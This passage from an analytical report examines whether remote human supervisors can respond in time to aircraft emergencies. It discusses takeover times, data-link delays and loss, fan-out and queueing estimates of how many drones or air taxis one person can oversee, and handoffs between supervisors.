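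FleetScape, the mixed-reality station described earlier, is instead designed to help one person follow a whole fleet. Xu and colleagues tested it with six experienced pilots, who supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers paused the simulation three times in each session, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. This measures awareness better than asking people how aware they feel.

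The average score for knowing the state of the drones, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. The score for knowing how the inspection as a whole was going fell much less, from 0.76 to 0.70. Pilots with larger fleets more often left the drones alone until an alert prompted them to step in. A supervisor with ten or more drones may therefore know little about the one that fails, and have to work out its situation after the alert.

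Xu and colleagues did not compare FleetScape with an ordinary screen, so the experiment can't show whether the display improved the pilots' awareness. The results cover awareness, workload and how much the drones inspected, but not how quickly pilots dealt with an alert. Some pilots had trouble selecting a moving drone when several were close together and had to pick it from a list instead. That problem would lengthen the switching stage, when a supervisor has the least time to spare.

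Simpler changes may save more time. The pilots in NASA's traffic experiment wanted the display to switch automatically to the aircraft in conflict, which could remove most of the two to three seconds they spent switching it themselves. They also wanted the station to recommend a manoeuvre for them to approve. Monk and colleagues cite earlier research in which such recommendations made pilots respond faster. About 70% of the pilots would also have let the software avoid traffic by itself when immediate action was needed.

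### Which emergencies a supervisor can reach

The measurements show roughly which emergencies a supervisor can help with in time. For a problem with a clear alert and few possible responses, such as a traffic conflict, 15 seconds is a reasonable estimate of the takeover time when one supervisor oversees up to five aircraft.

Responding to an unfamiliar failure takes longer. The NTSB allowed 35 seconds for Flight 1549's pilots, who were already in the aircraft, to recognise the loss of thrust and choose a response. Adding five seconds for the alert, switching and the link gives about 40 seconds for a remote supervisor. This is a rough estimate, and the supervisor could easily take longer if the readings were misleading.

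The table compares these estimates with the available time. The air taxi is assumed to have lost some of its power at 1,500 feet. It sinks at 500 feet a minute and needs one minute to reach a landing site.

| Emergency | Available time | Estimated takeover time | Can a supervisor act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone loses all lift at 400 feet and needs 100 feet for its parachute | 4 seconds | 15 seconds | No |
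| Light aircraft loses its engine at 500 feet, with the only field off to one side | Under 8 seconds | 40 seconds | No |
| Flight 1549 turns back to a runway | Probably under 35 seconds | 40 seconds | Probably not |
| One aircraft gets a red traffic alert | 25 seconds | 15 seconds | Usually |
| Two aircraft get yellow traffic alerts at once | 55 seconds | Up to 34 seconds | Usually |
| Air taxi loses some of its power at 1,500 feet | 2 minutes | 40 seconds | Yes, if it can keep flying by itself |
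| Airliner's only pilot collapses during the cruise | Many minutes | About 2 minutes | Yes, if the autopilot and link work |

A supervisor's chance to intervene in an emergency depends on whether the aircraft can stay in the air safely while the supervisor thinks, not just on its height. A drone at 400 feet whose delivery site is blocked may have several minutes if it can hover and has enough charge. If it stops producing lift at that height, it has about four seconds. An extra motor that lets a drone hover after another motor fails could therefore help its supervisor far more than a faster display.

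As the unions say, a person on the ground would usually be too late to respond to a sudden loss of lift or power at low altitude. This would be true even if every aircraft had its own supervisor. NASA's remote pilots took 5 seconds on average to react when they had only one aircraft, and the drone with the parachute has only 4.3 seconds. Only something on board can respond that fast. When an emergency leaves ten minutes, a supervisor with several aircraft normally has time to hand the others to colleagues and concentrate on the one in trouble.

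The number of aircraft per supervisor matters most in emergencies that leave between about 10 seconds and a minute to act. For example, an aircraft might get a traffic warning 19 seconds before a collision, as in the accident near Reagan National, and be able to climb at 1,000 feet a minute. If a remote pilot supervising only that aircraft needs 13 seconds to respond, it has 6 seconds to climb and gains about 100 feet. If the pilot is supervising five aircraft and needs 15 seconds, it has 4 seconds and gains about 67 feet. If the pilot is busy with another conflict and needs more than 30 seconds, the command arrives after the collision.

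## When the data link is slow or lost

The takeover estimates so far allow one second for the command-and-control link. The actual delay can be a fortieth of a second or ten seconds, depending on the equipment, and sometimes no command gets through.

### From the screen to the aircraft and back

When a supervisor tells an aircraft to stop following its route and hold position, the ground station sends the command as a short message through a nearby radio mast, a mobile phone network or a satellite. A receiver on the aircraft passes the message to the autopilot, which changes mode and sends back an acknowledgement. On one ground station, the new mode appears in red when the command goes out and turns white when the acknowledgement arrives. Until then, the supervisor cannot be sure that the aircraft received the command.

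That station belonged to uAvionix, a US company that sells link equipment. uAvionix's *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in Challenging Terrain Leveraging Path and Link Diversity* (2024), a report to the FAA, compares three links on one aircraft. A crewed Cessna carrying a drone's autopilot and radios made 15 flights around Flathead Lake in Montana, while staff on the ground sent it commands as if it were a drone. The table gives the typical delay from aircraft to ground and includes the company's earlier experience with L-band, a radio band that many aviation satellite services use. The round-trip times are based on the assumption that commands take equally long to travel from ground to aircraft.

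| Link | One-way delay | Round trip | Distance flown at 70 knots during the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | 0.025 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 6 feet |
| Starlink satellite | Under 0.1 seconds | Under 0.2 seconds | Under 24 feet |
| Mobile network (4G) | About 1 second | About 2 seconds | About 240 feet |
| L-band satellite | Over 1 second, often 5 to 10 | Over 2 seconds, often 10 to 20 | Over 240 feet, often 1,200 to 2,400 |

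The L-band round trips often fall within Moak's range of 3 to 30 seconds. Delays also vary during a flight. The mobile link sometimes took more than 15 seconds, and on one flight the software that chose between links switched to it even though Starlink appeared faster at the time.

### Which jobs can wait

Landing an aircraft by hand over a data link is only practical if the delay is very short. A light aircraft approaching at 70 knots sinks about 6 feet a second, and its pilot levels off only 10 to 20 feet above the runway. If the link has a two-second round-trip delay, the aircraft sinks about 12 feet after something goes wrong before even an instant correction takes effect.

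Pang, Kendall and Clarke (2025), in *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties*, simulated an F-16 that received its steering commands over a link. It completed its course less often as the delay grew or the signal dropped out more. At certain delays it circled a waypoint endlessly, even though the link never failed, and a slightly longer or shorter delay could stop this. An F-16 is far more agile than an air taxi, so the exact limits will differ, but the result suggests that a manual system that works at one delay may fail at a similar one.

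People who control distant robots often move them slightly, then wait to see the result. This works with a hovering drone, but an aeroplane has to keep moving.

Choosing a diversion is much easier. An aircraft at 150 knots covers less than one nautical mile during a 20-second round trip, which hardly matters if the chosen airport is 30 miles away. Responding to a traffic alert is of intermediate difficulty. With five aircraft and a one-second link delay, the full takeover took about 15 seconds. If the alert and the command each take 5 to 10 seconds to cross an L-band link, the takeover takes 24 to 34 seconds, while a red alert leaves about 25 seconds to respond.

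The unions' objection about delay is therefore strongest against designs that rely on someone on the ground to fly by hand, and much weaker against Wing's or Wisk's, whose supervisors have no manual controls. Wisk's supervisors may still need to talk to air traffic control, however. Pang and colleagues cite a study in which controllers could tolerate no more than 0.35 seconds of delay in their ground radio equipment, and the delay on a one-second voice link would exceed that.

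### What the standards permit

No single maximum delay applies to every remotely piloted aircraft. *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, requires a link good enough for the operation and the airspace, but gives no limit in seconds. The supervisor must get an alert when the link falls short. Flight-control messages take priority, followed by urgent detect-and-avoid messages and then conversations with air traffic control. Several of its chapters on specific radio and satellite systems contain only the words "to be developed".

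The printed volume applies from 26 November 2026. But Diotalevi, who represents an air traffic controllers' federation on ICAO's expert panel, reported in 2024 that ICAO had decided to postpone its standards for remotely piloted aircraft until November 2028. He gave unclear link procedures as part of the reason. CAAF's *SD ATELCOM VOL VI* (2025), a national version from Fiji's regulator, still gives the 2026 date.

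UK CAA's *OSO 6*, guidance from Britain's aviation regulator, asks each applicant to identify the link performance that its operation needs. The main measures are:

- **Transaction expiry time:** the longest that an exchange of messages may take.
- **Availability:** the probability that an exchange can start when someone needs it.
- **Continuity:** the probability that an exchange, once started, finishes in time.
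- **Integrity:** the probability that the link causes no undetected error.

The choice of expiry time can raise or lower a link's measured availability. uAvionix set it at 15 seconds and measured availability of 90.2% for direct radio, 97.4% for the mobile network, 98.5% for Starlink and 99.98% for the three combined. The company says all the radio types exceed the 99.9% often required for safety-critical aviation communications, but by its own figures only the combination does. A link that had been silent for 14 seconds still counted as available. The falling drone in the previous section had 4.3 seconds to release its parachute, so high availability on this measure would not mean that a command could save it.

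### How an aircraft decides that the link is gone

A link can fade in and out before it fails. In *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues compare this to a phone call on a train entering a tunnel, when fragments of speech still get through but conversation is impossible. ICAO calls the first stage an interruption, which becomes a lost link if it lasts longer than a set "decision time".

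A 2020 working paper for ICAO's panel proposed that aircraft wait after losing the link before starting their emergency plan, for 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and four minutes elsewhere. If the wait is too short, brief dropouts like those on uAvionix's mobile link will cause needless diversions. If it is too long, the aircraft flies on with nobody able to command it and no emergency plan under way. At 160 knots, it covers 1.3 nautical miles in 30 seconds and almost 11 in four minutes.

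Once the aircraft treats the link as lost, it sets its transponder, which identifies it to air traffic control, to code 7400. It generally stays on its current route at first, which gives controllers and other pilots time to make room. After a set period, it continues to its destination, diverts or circles, depending on its plan.

Under guidance from the US standards body RTCA, an arriving aircraft that loses its link should fly to the end of its last clearance from air traffic control, complete its standard arrival route if it is already on one, then follow the published approach and land. If the link comes back on the way, ICAO requires the remote pilot to take an action before normal control resumes. The pilot and controller must also agree on how the aircraft will rejoin its route.

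Landing is a problem for large aircraft. When Sakakeeny and colleagues wrote, no landing system was certified for routine uncrewed use. They assumed an uncrewed aircraft would need the most precise type of radio landing guidance, which lets crewed airliners land when the pilots cannot see the runway. Their test airport, Fort Worth Alliance in Texas, had this guidance in only one direction on one runway.

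### Why air traffic control needs the plan beforehand

Controllers cannot turn an aircraft that has lost its link, so they have to move other aircraft out of its way, and they need to know where it will go to do that.

Sakakeeny and colleagues tested this with 99 simulated flights by uncrewed Cessna Caravans into Fort Worth Alliance. The simulation also included about 4,700 real flights recorded one morning in January 2022. The recorded aircraft could not react, so the researchers counted how many of them each Caravan came too close to. This count roughly measures the extra work for controllers and other pilots, and does not predict collisions.

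For flights from Shreveport, Louisiana, the standard lost-link procedure led straight over Dallas-Fort Worth International, one of the world's busiest airports. The median Caravan on this route came too close to six aircraft (within three nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically), compared with five on its normal route. A route around the busy area reduced this to three. The direct route was a poor choice, even though a controller could easily predict it. Traffic also changed quickly, so Caravans that flew the same route at different times could have very different counts, ranging from zero to eight in the most extreme case.

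### Emergencies that take the link as well

Some emergencies can also cut the link that the supervisor needs to deal with them.

An engine failure can cut the data link by cutting its electrical supply. When an Air Transat airliner ran out of fuel over the Atlantic, it lost electrical power along with its engines. According to ALPA, a small wind-driven turbine then powered the flight instruments and the hydraulics for the controls. On a remotely piloted airliner, the link equipment would also need emergency power, or the pilot on the ground would lose contact with the aircraft.

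Loss of control can turn an antenna away from its satellite. uAvionix attributes Starlink's high availability to steady flight and a clear view of the sky. The company had asked the Cessna's crew to bank less than 20 degrees and to climb or descend no faster than 500 feet a minute. A tumbling drone would meet none of these conditions, so the 98.5% figure may not apply in an emergency.

Hills can block direct radio. The Montana flights, which used a single ground station, went almost 40 minutes out of more than four hours without a valid message over direct radio. The company had planned some of these gaps to test the other links. Its coverage maps looked much the same at 100 feet above the ground as at 10,000 feet above sea level, so flying higher would have done little to close the gaps. An aircraft that has to land in the nearest field may end up behind a ridge that blocks the signal.

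Jamming could block satellite navigation as well as the data link. Under Ljungren and McLaughlin's minimum rules, a drone flies to a preset landing zone after a link fault, but lands after a navigation fault. If it loses both, the rules conflict, and the drone may be unable to find the landing zone.

Carrying several links protects against some of these failures, but the radios are all on the same aircraft, so one problem could affect them all. If uAvionix's three links had failed independently, all three would have been unavailable at once for about 0.6 seconds in 4.3 hours. The actual total was about three seconds. That is too short to prove a shared cause, but it is a reason not to rely on an estimate made by multiplying the three failure rates.

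### An airliner that loses its ground pilot

When a person on the ground replaces one of an airliner's two pilots, the data link becomes safety-critical because responsibility is shared with the ground, as Driscoll, Roy and Ponchak (2017) point out in *Cyber Safety and Security for Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*. Schmid and Korn (2018), in *The Operational Issue of an Airliner's Reduced-Crew Caused by Data-link Break-up*, examined what happens when that link fails. They used cognitive work analysis, which maps the tasks in a system, and social network analysis, which maps who interacts with whom. ALPA cites their study when it warns that natural or deliberate interference could cut off help from the ground.

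In a follow-up, *Evaluating the reduced flight deck crew concept using cognitive work analysis*, Schmid, Korn and Stanton (2019) counted the tasks that could fall to the lone pilot in each phase of flight.

| Phase | Tasks with the link working | Tasks with the link lost |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | 23 | 54 |
| Cruise | 34 | 34 |
| Arrival | 46 | 85 |
| Whole flight | 103 | 173 |

All the extra work comes during departure and arrival, because the pilot already handles a normal cruise alone. This supports the unions' concern about emergencies near the ground. But the count gives a quick check the same weight as a difficult decision, and only one airline pilot reviewed the analysis. Schmid and colleagues say the analysis still needs testing with people in simulators.

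They also warn that the link could fail just as the lone pilot collapses, leaving nobody in control. They propose that the automation follow the programmed route during a short outage and make an emergency landing at a nearby airport if the link does not return. *Managing a Data-link Failure of a Single-piloted Airliner during Flight* (Wies, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) reaches the same conclusion in a hazard analysis, and suggests that software should monitor the link's quality and alert the pilot.

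Losing the data link can justify an emergency landing even when the aircraft and its pilot are both fine, although an airline could not afford many such landings. The flight has lost its backup pilot, and the automatic landing system would be the only protection if the remaining pilot collapsed. An airliner that depends on ground support therefore also needs a way to land without it.

### Surviving without the link

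Even a very reliable link will sometimes fail in a large fleet. If 100 aircraft each fly 2,000 hours a year with a link that is available 99.98% of the time, the fleet will spend 40 hours a year without a usable link. Any aircraft that a regulator allows to fly must therefore be able to avoid traffic, stay under control and land safely with nobody commanding it.

This supports the third view, that aircraft need onboard capability, but a preset plan may not suit every emergency. Continuing along the route for several minutes makes sense for a healthy aircraft but could be fatal if a motor is failing. A plan loaded before take-off may also send the aircraft to a landing pad that has since closed. The software needs to put urgent failures ahead of the lost-link plan, and the supervisor can help by updating the plan in flight while the link still works. Sending a new landing site can usually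 wait ten seconds, so even a slow link is good enough.

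## How many aircraft one person can watch, and what happens when two need help

Even with a working link and a minute to act, a supervisor can respond too late because they are already attending to another aircraft. This risk grows with the number of aircraft per supervisor, which is the third point of disagreement. Companies expect to raise the number because each aircraft rarely needs help. ALPA suspects the right number may be one. People who want the aircraft to handle the first moments of an emergency alone care less about the number than about which problems the supervisor must still handle.

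### Fan-out

The first estimates of how many vehicles one person can manage were for ground robots. The estimated number, called fan-out, is based on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring its performance back up.

Suppose a vehicle can go 120 seconds without attention and then needs 30 seconds of it. When the person finishes with the first vehicle, they have 120 seconds before it needs them again, which is enough to help four others for 30 seconds each. They can therefore manage five vehicles:

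fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5

This person never rests, always knows which vehicle is next, and never has two vehicles needing help at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, made the estimate less generous by adding the time that vehicles spend waiting for attention:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

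If each vehicle waits 30 seconds, fan-out falls to 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3. A vehicle may wait because the person is helping another one or has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell treat the result as an upper limit rather than a forecast of how many vehicles someone could control.

To measure the waiting, they had 12 people, mostly officers and military cadets, supervise four simulated combat drones. The drones followed planned routes to their targets, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each participant used one of four versions of the planning software. The simplest version listed the schedule in a table. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the participant stopped it within 30 seconds, a form of control by exception.

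Drones waited an average of 35 seconds because of queues and 264 seconds because the participant had not noticed a problem. Including this waiting in the formula cut the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 36% cut was for the most automated version, which should have left people with little to do.

Another version highlighted busy periods in advance and suggested ways to spread out the work. The participants who used it focused so much on improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help. Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real flight, so the percentages are rough. But unnoticed problems caused so much more delay than queues that a reliable alarm would probably add more capacity than a quicker way to send commands.

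### Wing's pilots with up to 96 drones

Adams and colleagues, the Oregon State University researchers who worked with Wing, object to the belief that people perform worse with more aircraft. They trace it to research from the early 2010s on ground robots, which were far less autonomous than today's delivery drones. That research began earlier, and Cummings and Mitchell had already applied it to aircraft in 2008. But the combat drones they studied kept needing new routes and decisions about targets, so the objection about autonomy also applies to their work.

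The formula also stops being useful when drones are highly automated. If a drone can fly for an hour before it needs 30 seconds of attention, fan-out is 3,600 ÷ 30 + 1 = 121. The supervisor is then limited by whether they can notice a rare problem and respond in time, rather than by routine work. The formula can't account for this because it uses averages.

Adams and colleagues tested six Wing pilots in the company's simulator. In the first one-hour session, each pilot had an average of 27 drones in flight if the fleet used 10 launch sites, or 31 if it used 24. In the second session, all six pilots had 24 launch sites and a larger fleet. The researchers wanted 80 to 100 drones in the air, and the number peaked at 96. The average was 90 in the first week of testing but 62 in the second, and they could not find out why.

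The pilots wore sensors that recorded their heart rate, muscle activity, eye movements and speech. Software turned these signals into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 20 to 59 considered normal. The scores generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the smaller and larger fleets. A computer model had predicted average scores of about 78 and 92, which would have meant overload in both.

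The design of the job helps explain why the extra drones made so little difference. Pilots spent most of their time looking at the display of crewed aircraft, and crewed traffic over Dallas does not increase when Wing launches more drones. When the weather turned bad, the right response was to pause new deliveries across the whole system, which takes no more work with 90 drones than with 30.

Adams and colleagues claim too much when they write that their results "debunk" the theory that more aircraft make pilots perform worse. They tested only six people, all of whom flew the larger fleet second, after an hour's practice. None flew with only a few drones for comparison. The scripted events were encounters with crewed aircraft and a change in the weather, so no pilot had to deal with a faulty drone, let alone two at once.

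The pilots' scores for situation awareness, which the researchers call good to very good, also came from easy questions. One question asked which nearby aircraft was the most erratic, and in four of the six parts of each session, any aircraft on the display counted as correct. The other two asked whether the pilot expected the system's status or operability to change soon, and the correct answer was almost always no. A few pilots had still not paused deliveries when the researchers asked these questions after the weather report changed. The last question came nearly six minutes after the change. The researchers think these pilots probably had not noticed the new weather report.

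Pilots in the FleetScape experiment were asked harder questions, and they knew much less about the state of their drones when they had fifteen than when they had five. The two results are compatible because a supervisor of a large fleet may know little about each drone and still be comfortable for an hour, as long as no drone needs a decision.

### A hundred drones in a computer model

The figure of 100 drones per person also appears in *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a report by ASSURE, a group of universities that the FAA funds to study drones. The project, known as A26, modelled two jobs. In the first, a person in an office supervised up to 100 drones making separate deliveries. In the second, a person outdoors supervised up to 11 drones of different types that worked together to light controlled fires along a ridge.

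The researchers chose these fleet sizes as inputs to the model, so the report does not show that one person can safely supervise 100 drones. The project was originally going to include a simulation with human participants, but in September 2021 this was replaced with more modelling. ASSURE concluded that the results raised further questions, which the FAA would have to resolve before writing substantial rules for one person supervising several drones.

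The Wing study later partly tested this kind of modelling. Adams, who led both projects, used results from A26 to build the model that predicted overload for Wing's pilots, but the sensors then recorded normal workload. The model erred on the side of caution, but by enough to show that a model cannot replace an experiment with people.

ASSURE reviewed about 100 earlier papers and found no field studies in which people flew several drones on missions like the ones companies now plan. Few of the papers measured safety directly, for example by counting collisions or lost aircraft, and many relied on people's own ratings of their workload. Most participants in the experiments had no drone pilot's certificate or other aviation experience.

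### From four aircraft to ten at NASA

NASA's Langley Research Center has studied much smaller numbers of aircraft, using the research ground station described earlier. Researchers from Langley and the Florida Institute of Technology presented their latest findings in January 2026 at the SciTech conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). According to AIAA's magazine, Aerospace America, the researchers first flew five drones at once, each with its own supervisor. They then ran simulations in which one person monitored several aircraft, and asked the operators for feedback.

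For ten aircraft, the operators saw only static mock-ups of the display. They said monitoring ten would significantly reduce their attention to the rest of the station. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new display.

This is useful advice for a designer, but it does not show that performance breaks down at five aircraft or at ten, because nobody supervised ten moving aircraft. People stated the finding more firmly as they repeated it. A consultant who attended the talk told the magazine that the researchers had said more than four aircraft would be problematic, and called this the first indication of a practical ratio. By July, Brinkmann, a reporter for the same magazine, was summarising the research as finding that more than four aircraft could overwhelm one person, although Michael Politowicz,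 a co-author of the paper, had told him that the limit depends on what the operator has to do.

The operators' other complaint, that they could not monitor several aircraft at once, matters more for emergencies. They said they would need automation to take over the routine work so that they could concentrate on whichever aircraft was in trouble, but the other aircraft keep moving while they do that.

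Langley designed another experiment to test how such an interruption affects a supervisor's knowledge of the other aircraft. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, describe a plan for 30 drone operators and pilots to watch ten-minute recordings of two or four air taxis. A memory task interrupts them, as a problem with one aircraft would. The researchers then ask for each air taxi's position, altitude and heading, and where it will go next. They can separate the effect of distraction from that of having more aircraft by varying the length and frequency of the interruptions.

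Chancey and Politowicz expected longer interruptions to leave people with less accurate knowledge, partly because people often fail to notice what changed while they were looking away. An earlier study they cite partly supports this. Students watched one, two or three videos of vehicles, and those who were interrupted understood the situation less well, but the interruptions did not significantly affect how well they perceived its details.

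The two researchers answer "it depends" to the question of how many vehicles one person can handle. The earlier estimates they list range from two aircraft to 12 missiles, and the delivery company Zipline has used one person for 24 drones.

### Three air taxis in a simulator

The most relevant test for air taxis took place in 2026, when Wisk and NASA simulated one supervisor overseeing three aircraft over four days. Wisk (2026) says the simulation connected the company's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to NASA's nearby air traffic control simulator. Wisk's supervisors took the aircraft along fixed routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 40 miles apart, and talked to air traffic controllers supplied by NASA. Ryan (2026) reports in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* that the controllers used their existing procedures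 and handled conventional traffic at the same time.

The researchers measured how quickly people responded to messages, how long tasks were delayed, how aware the supervisors were of the situation, and how heavy they found their workload. The supervisors rated their workload using two standard questionnaires, NASA's Task Load Index and the Bedford scale.

The scenarios included emergencies. Annie Cheng, who manages Wisk's operations programme, told Brinkmann that an emergency might lead an aircraft to break off its approach and land elsewhere. She also said the test showed how one supervisor could face several emergencies at once. Few other tests have covered this situation, which worries critics most.

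Wisk announced that the simulation had shown that one supervisor for three aircraft was feasible, but it published no response times, workload scores or error counts. It also declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights the simulation included. Without those numbers, nobody outside the project can tell whether the supervisors handled two emergencies easily or barely, or how they compared with supervisors who had one aircraft each. The supervisors worked for Wisk, so they probably knew its system better than new recruits would.

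NASA had already done a similar study in September 2022, although Brinkmann reports Wisk's statement that this one was the first of its kind in controlled airspace. NASA had 12 pilots supervise four or twelve simulated air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. The published numbers show how a supervisor's work increases as the fleet grows.

### How a queue grows

The pilots in the 2022 experiment had to call air traffic control at fixed points on the route. A northbound flight needed seven calls, including a request to enter the airspace around San Francisco's airport. The pilots averaged about 5,000 hours in crewed aircraft, but with twelve air taxis, their workload ratings were near the top of the scale. Mistakes such as using the wrong call sign or frequency were common even with four air taxis.

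In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler used recordings from the experiment to work out what would happen at fleet sizes between those tested. They timed 1,075 radio exchanges, which averaged about 14 seconds. They then simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each fleet size from four to twelve to see how often calls came due.

They put these figures into a standard queueing model, in which tasks come up at random and one person deals with them one at a time. The share of time that the supervisor is busy equals the number of calls per second multiplied by the length of a call. The average wait before a call can begin is:

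waiting time = length of a call × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

| Aircraft | Time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before a call | Longest queue in a half-hour, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds | 5.3 calls |

Tripling the number of aircraft makes the wait almost ten times as long. The share of time the supervisor is busy grows steadily with the fleet, but a queue can shrink only when the supervisor has time to spare, and a larger fleet leaves less of it. The supervisor's longest stretch of calls without a break was 59 seconds in one simulated half-hour with four aircraft, and eleven and a half minutes in one with twelve.

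Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which people performed worse when they were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. On that basis, six to ten aircraft would suit one supervisor in this operation. But they doubt that the same range applies to every kind of supervision, and the calculation counts only radio calls. A supervisor who also has to watch the weather or approve a diversion would reach 70% with fewer aircraft.

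Some of the model's assumptions make the wait too long and others make it too short. The model treats call lengths as highly variable, but most of the recorded calls were of similar length. Correcting for this with a standard formula would cut the wait with twelve aircraft from 56 seconds to about 32. But the model also allows no time for switching between calls. If each switch took three seconds and calls kept coming at the same rate, a supervisor with four aircraft would be busy 34% of the time instead of 28%. With twelve, it would rise from 80% to about 97%, and the queue would hardly ever clear. A small display flaw that slows switching can therefore be harmless in a trial with four aircraft but make twelve unmanageable.

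The model takes calls in order, but a real supervisor would normally handle an engine failure before any waiting routine requests. At worst, the supervisor would first finish the call in progress, which would usually take less than ten seconds. The routine calls would then wait longer, which can cause trouble if an aircraft reaches the edge of an airspace without permission to enter. If two emergencies happen at once, the supervisor cannot put both first.

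### When two aircraft need help at once

Suppose each aircraft needs its supervisor's help 1% of the time, which is 36 seconds in every flight hour, and that problems on different aircraft have nothing to do with each other. While the supervisor is helping one aircraft, each of the others has a 99% chance of being fine. With N aircraft, the chance that at least one of the others also needs help is:

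1 − 0.99^(N − 1)

If each aircraft independently needs help 1% of the time, then when one needs help, the chance that another does too is about 2% with three aircraft and 17% with twenty. The total time with two or more in trouble grows even faster, because the supervisor also has to help more often when there are more aircraft. Over 1,500 working hours a year, that time is about 27 minutes with three aircraft and 25 hours with twenty. It grows this much because any two aircraft can have problems at the same time, and there are only 3 possible pairs among three aircraft but 190 among twenty.

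Better automation can offset this. If each of twenty aircraft needed help only 0.1% of the time, the chance that another would need help at the same time as the first would be about 1.9%, slightly less than with three aircraft at 1%. A company whose aircraft needed help a tenth as often could therefore go from three per supervisor to twenty without making it more likely that the supervisor is busy when an aircraft needs help. This is the companies' best argument, but it depends on how often their aircraft need help, which outsiders rarely know. Urban Air Mobility News reports that a subgroup of NASA's working group is developing simulations to quantify how and when people might need to intervene.

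The harm from a delay depends on whether the second aircraft can wait. In NASA's traffic-alert experiment, the second of two aircraft in conflict waited about 30 seconds for a command. A drone hovering over a blocked delivery site loses only battery charge in that time. An air taxi waiting for a decision on where to land may sink too low to reach the best landing site.

### One cause, many aircraft

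The calculation so far assumes that problems affect each aircraft independently, but some of the most likely problems affect many at once. A storm can close every landing site in a city within a few minutes. A faulty software update can affect every aircraft that has installed it. A mobile network failure can cut the link to every aircraft in the area.

Even rare shared causes change the odds that two aircraft will need help at once. Suppose each aircraft still needs help 1% of the time, but a tenth of that time comes from events that affect the supervisor's whole fleet. The table compares the two cases and shows how long the last aircraft would wait if all of them needed 30 seconds of help at the same moment.

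| Aircraft | Chance of a second problem, all causes separate | Chance of a second problem, one-tenth shared | Wait for the last aircraft in a shared event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 12% | 1 minute |
| 5 | 4% | 13% | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 4½ minutes |
| 20 | 17% | 24% | 9½ minutes |

The shared events raise the chance of a second problem sixfold for a supervisor with three aircraft, so a company that multiplies separate failure rates will badly underestimate the risk even with so few aircraft per supervisor. The chance rises less for a supervisor with twenty aircraft, but in a shared event that supervisor faces twenty problems instead of two.

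The supervisor's options also depend on why the aircraft need help. For delivery drones, bad weather is the easiest problem to handle, because one command can stop all new flights, as in the Wing experiment. It is harder for air taxis, because those already in the air may have to divert, and several may need the same landing site. The company can reduce the rush to find sites by reserving alternatives before take-off, as Boeing plans to do.

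A software fault is worse, because the supervisor may not be able to trust the automation on any aircraft in the fleet. Colleagues cannot help much if their aircraft run the same software. A company can reduce this risk by installing each update on a few aircraft first, so that if it has a fault, a supervisor has one faulty aircraft to handle instead of twenty.

During a network outage, a supervisor cannot help an aircraft that has lost its last link, so having one supervisor per aircraft is at first no better than having one for the whole fleet. The number of supervisors matters again when the network returns, because someone has to find out whether each aircraft is circling, diverting or landing, and agree with air traffic control how those still flying will rejoin their routes.

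The wait in the last column of the table is dangerous only if the aircraft cannot stay safe without help for that long. Under these assumptions, an air taxi company that wants each supervisor to watch ten aircraft would have to show that every aircraft can stay safe unaided for at least four and a half minutes after a shared event, rather than just the few seconds a supervisor takes to answer one alert.

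### Handing an aircraft to a colleague

A supervisor with too much to do can hand off some aircraft to someone else. Wolter and Davikoff, in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, report how 13 experts thought this should work. In May 2022, NASA brought together three airline or other commercial pilots, three drone pilots, an airline dispatcher and six air traffic controllers. Over eight days they discussed 25 scenarios involving uncrewed aircraft about the size of small commuter planes. They did not carry out any handoffs, so the study did not test their advice.

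The experts first had to decide when handoffs would happen. If one supervisor keeps an aircraft from take-off to landing, a handoff is needed only at the end of a shift or when something goes wrong. In NASA's scenarios, each flight had one supervisor while it was on the ground, another while it was near the airport and a third for the cruise. Each supervisor would know one area well, including its weather and traffic, but every flight would change hands several times even when nothing went wrong.

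For these planned handoffs, the experts recommended choosing a time when little is happening, such as near the boundary between two controllers' areas and before the first call to the next controller. They wanted supervisors for the same region to sit together, so that the one taking over could first watch over the other's shoulder. Software would fill in a checklist with the aircraft's position, altitude, speed, clearances, faults and nearby traffic, and the supervisors would check it.

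For unplanned handoffs, the pilots generally preferred to keep the aircraft in trouble and hand off the others, because a colleague can understand a normal flight much faster. They made an exception for busy airspace. If one aircraft is working normally on approach to a major airport and a faulty one is in a quiet cruise, the supervisor might do better to keep the one on approach and hand off the faulty one, since the approach leaves less time for someone new to catch up.

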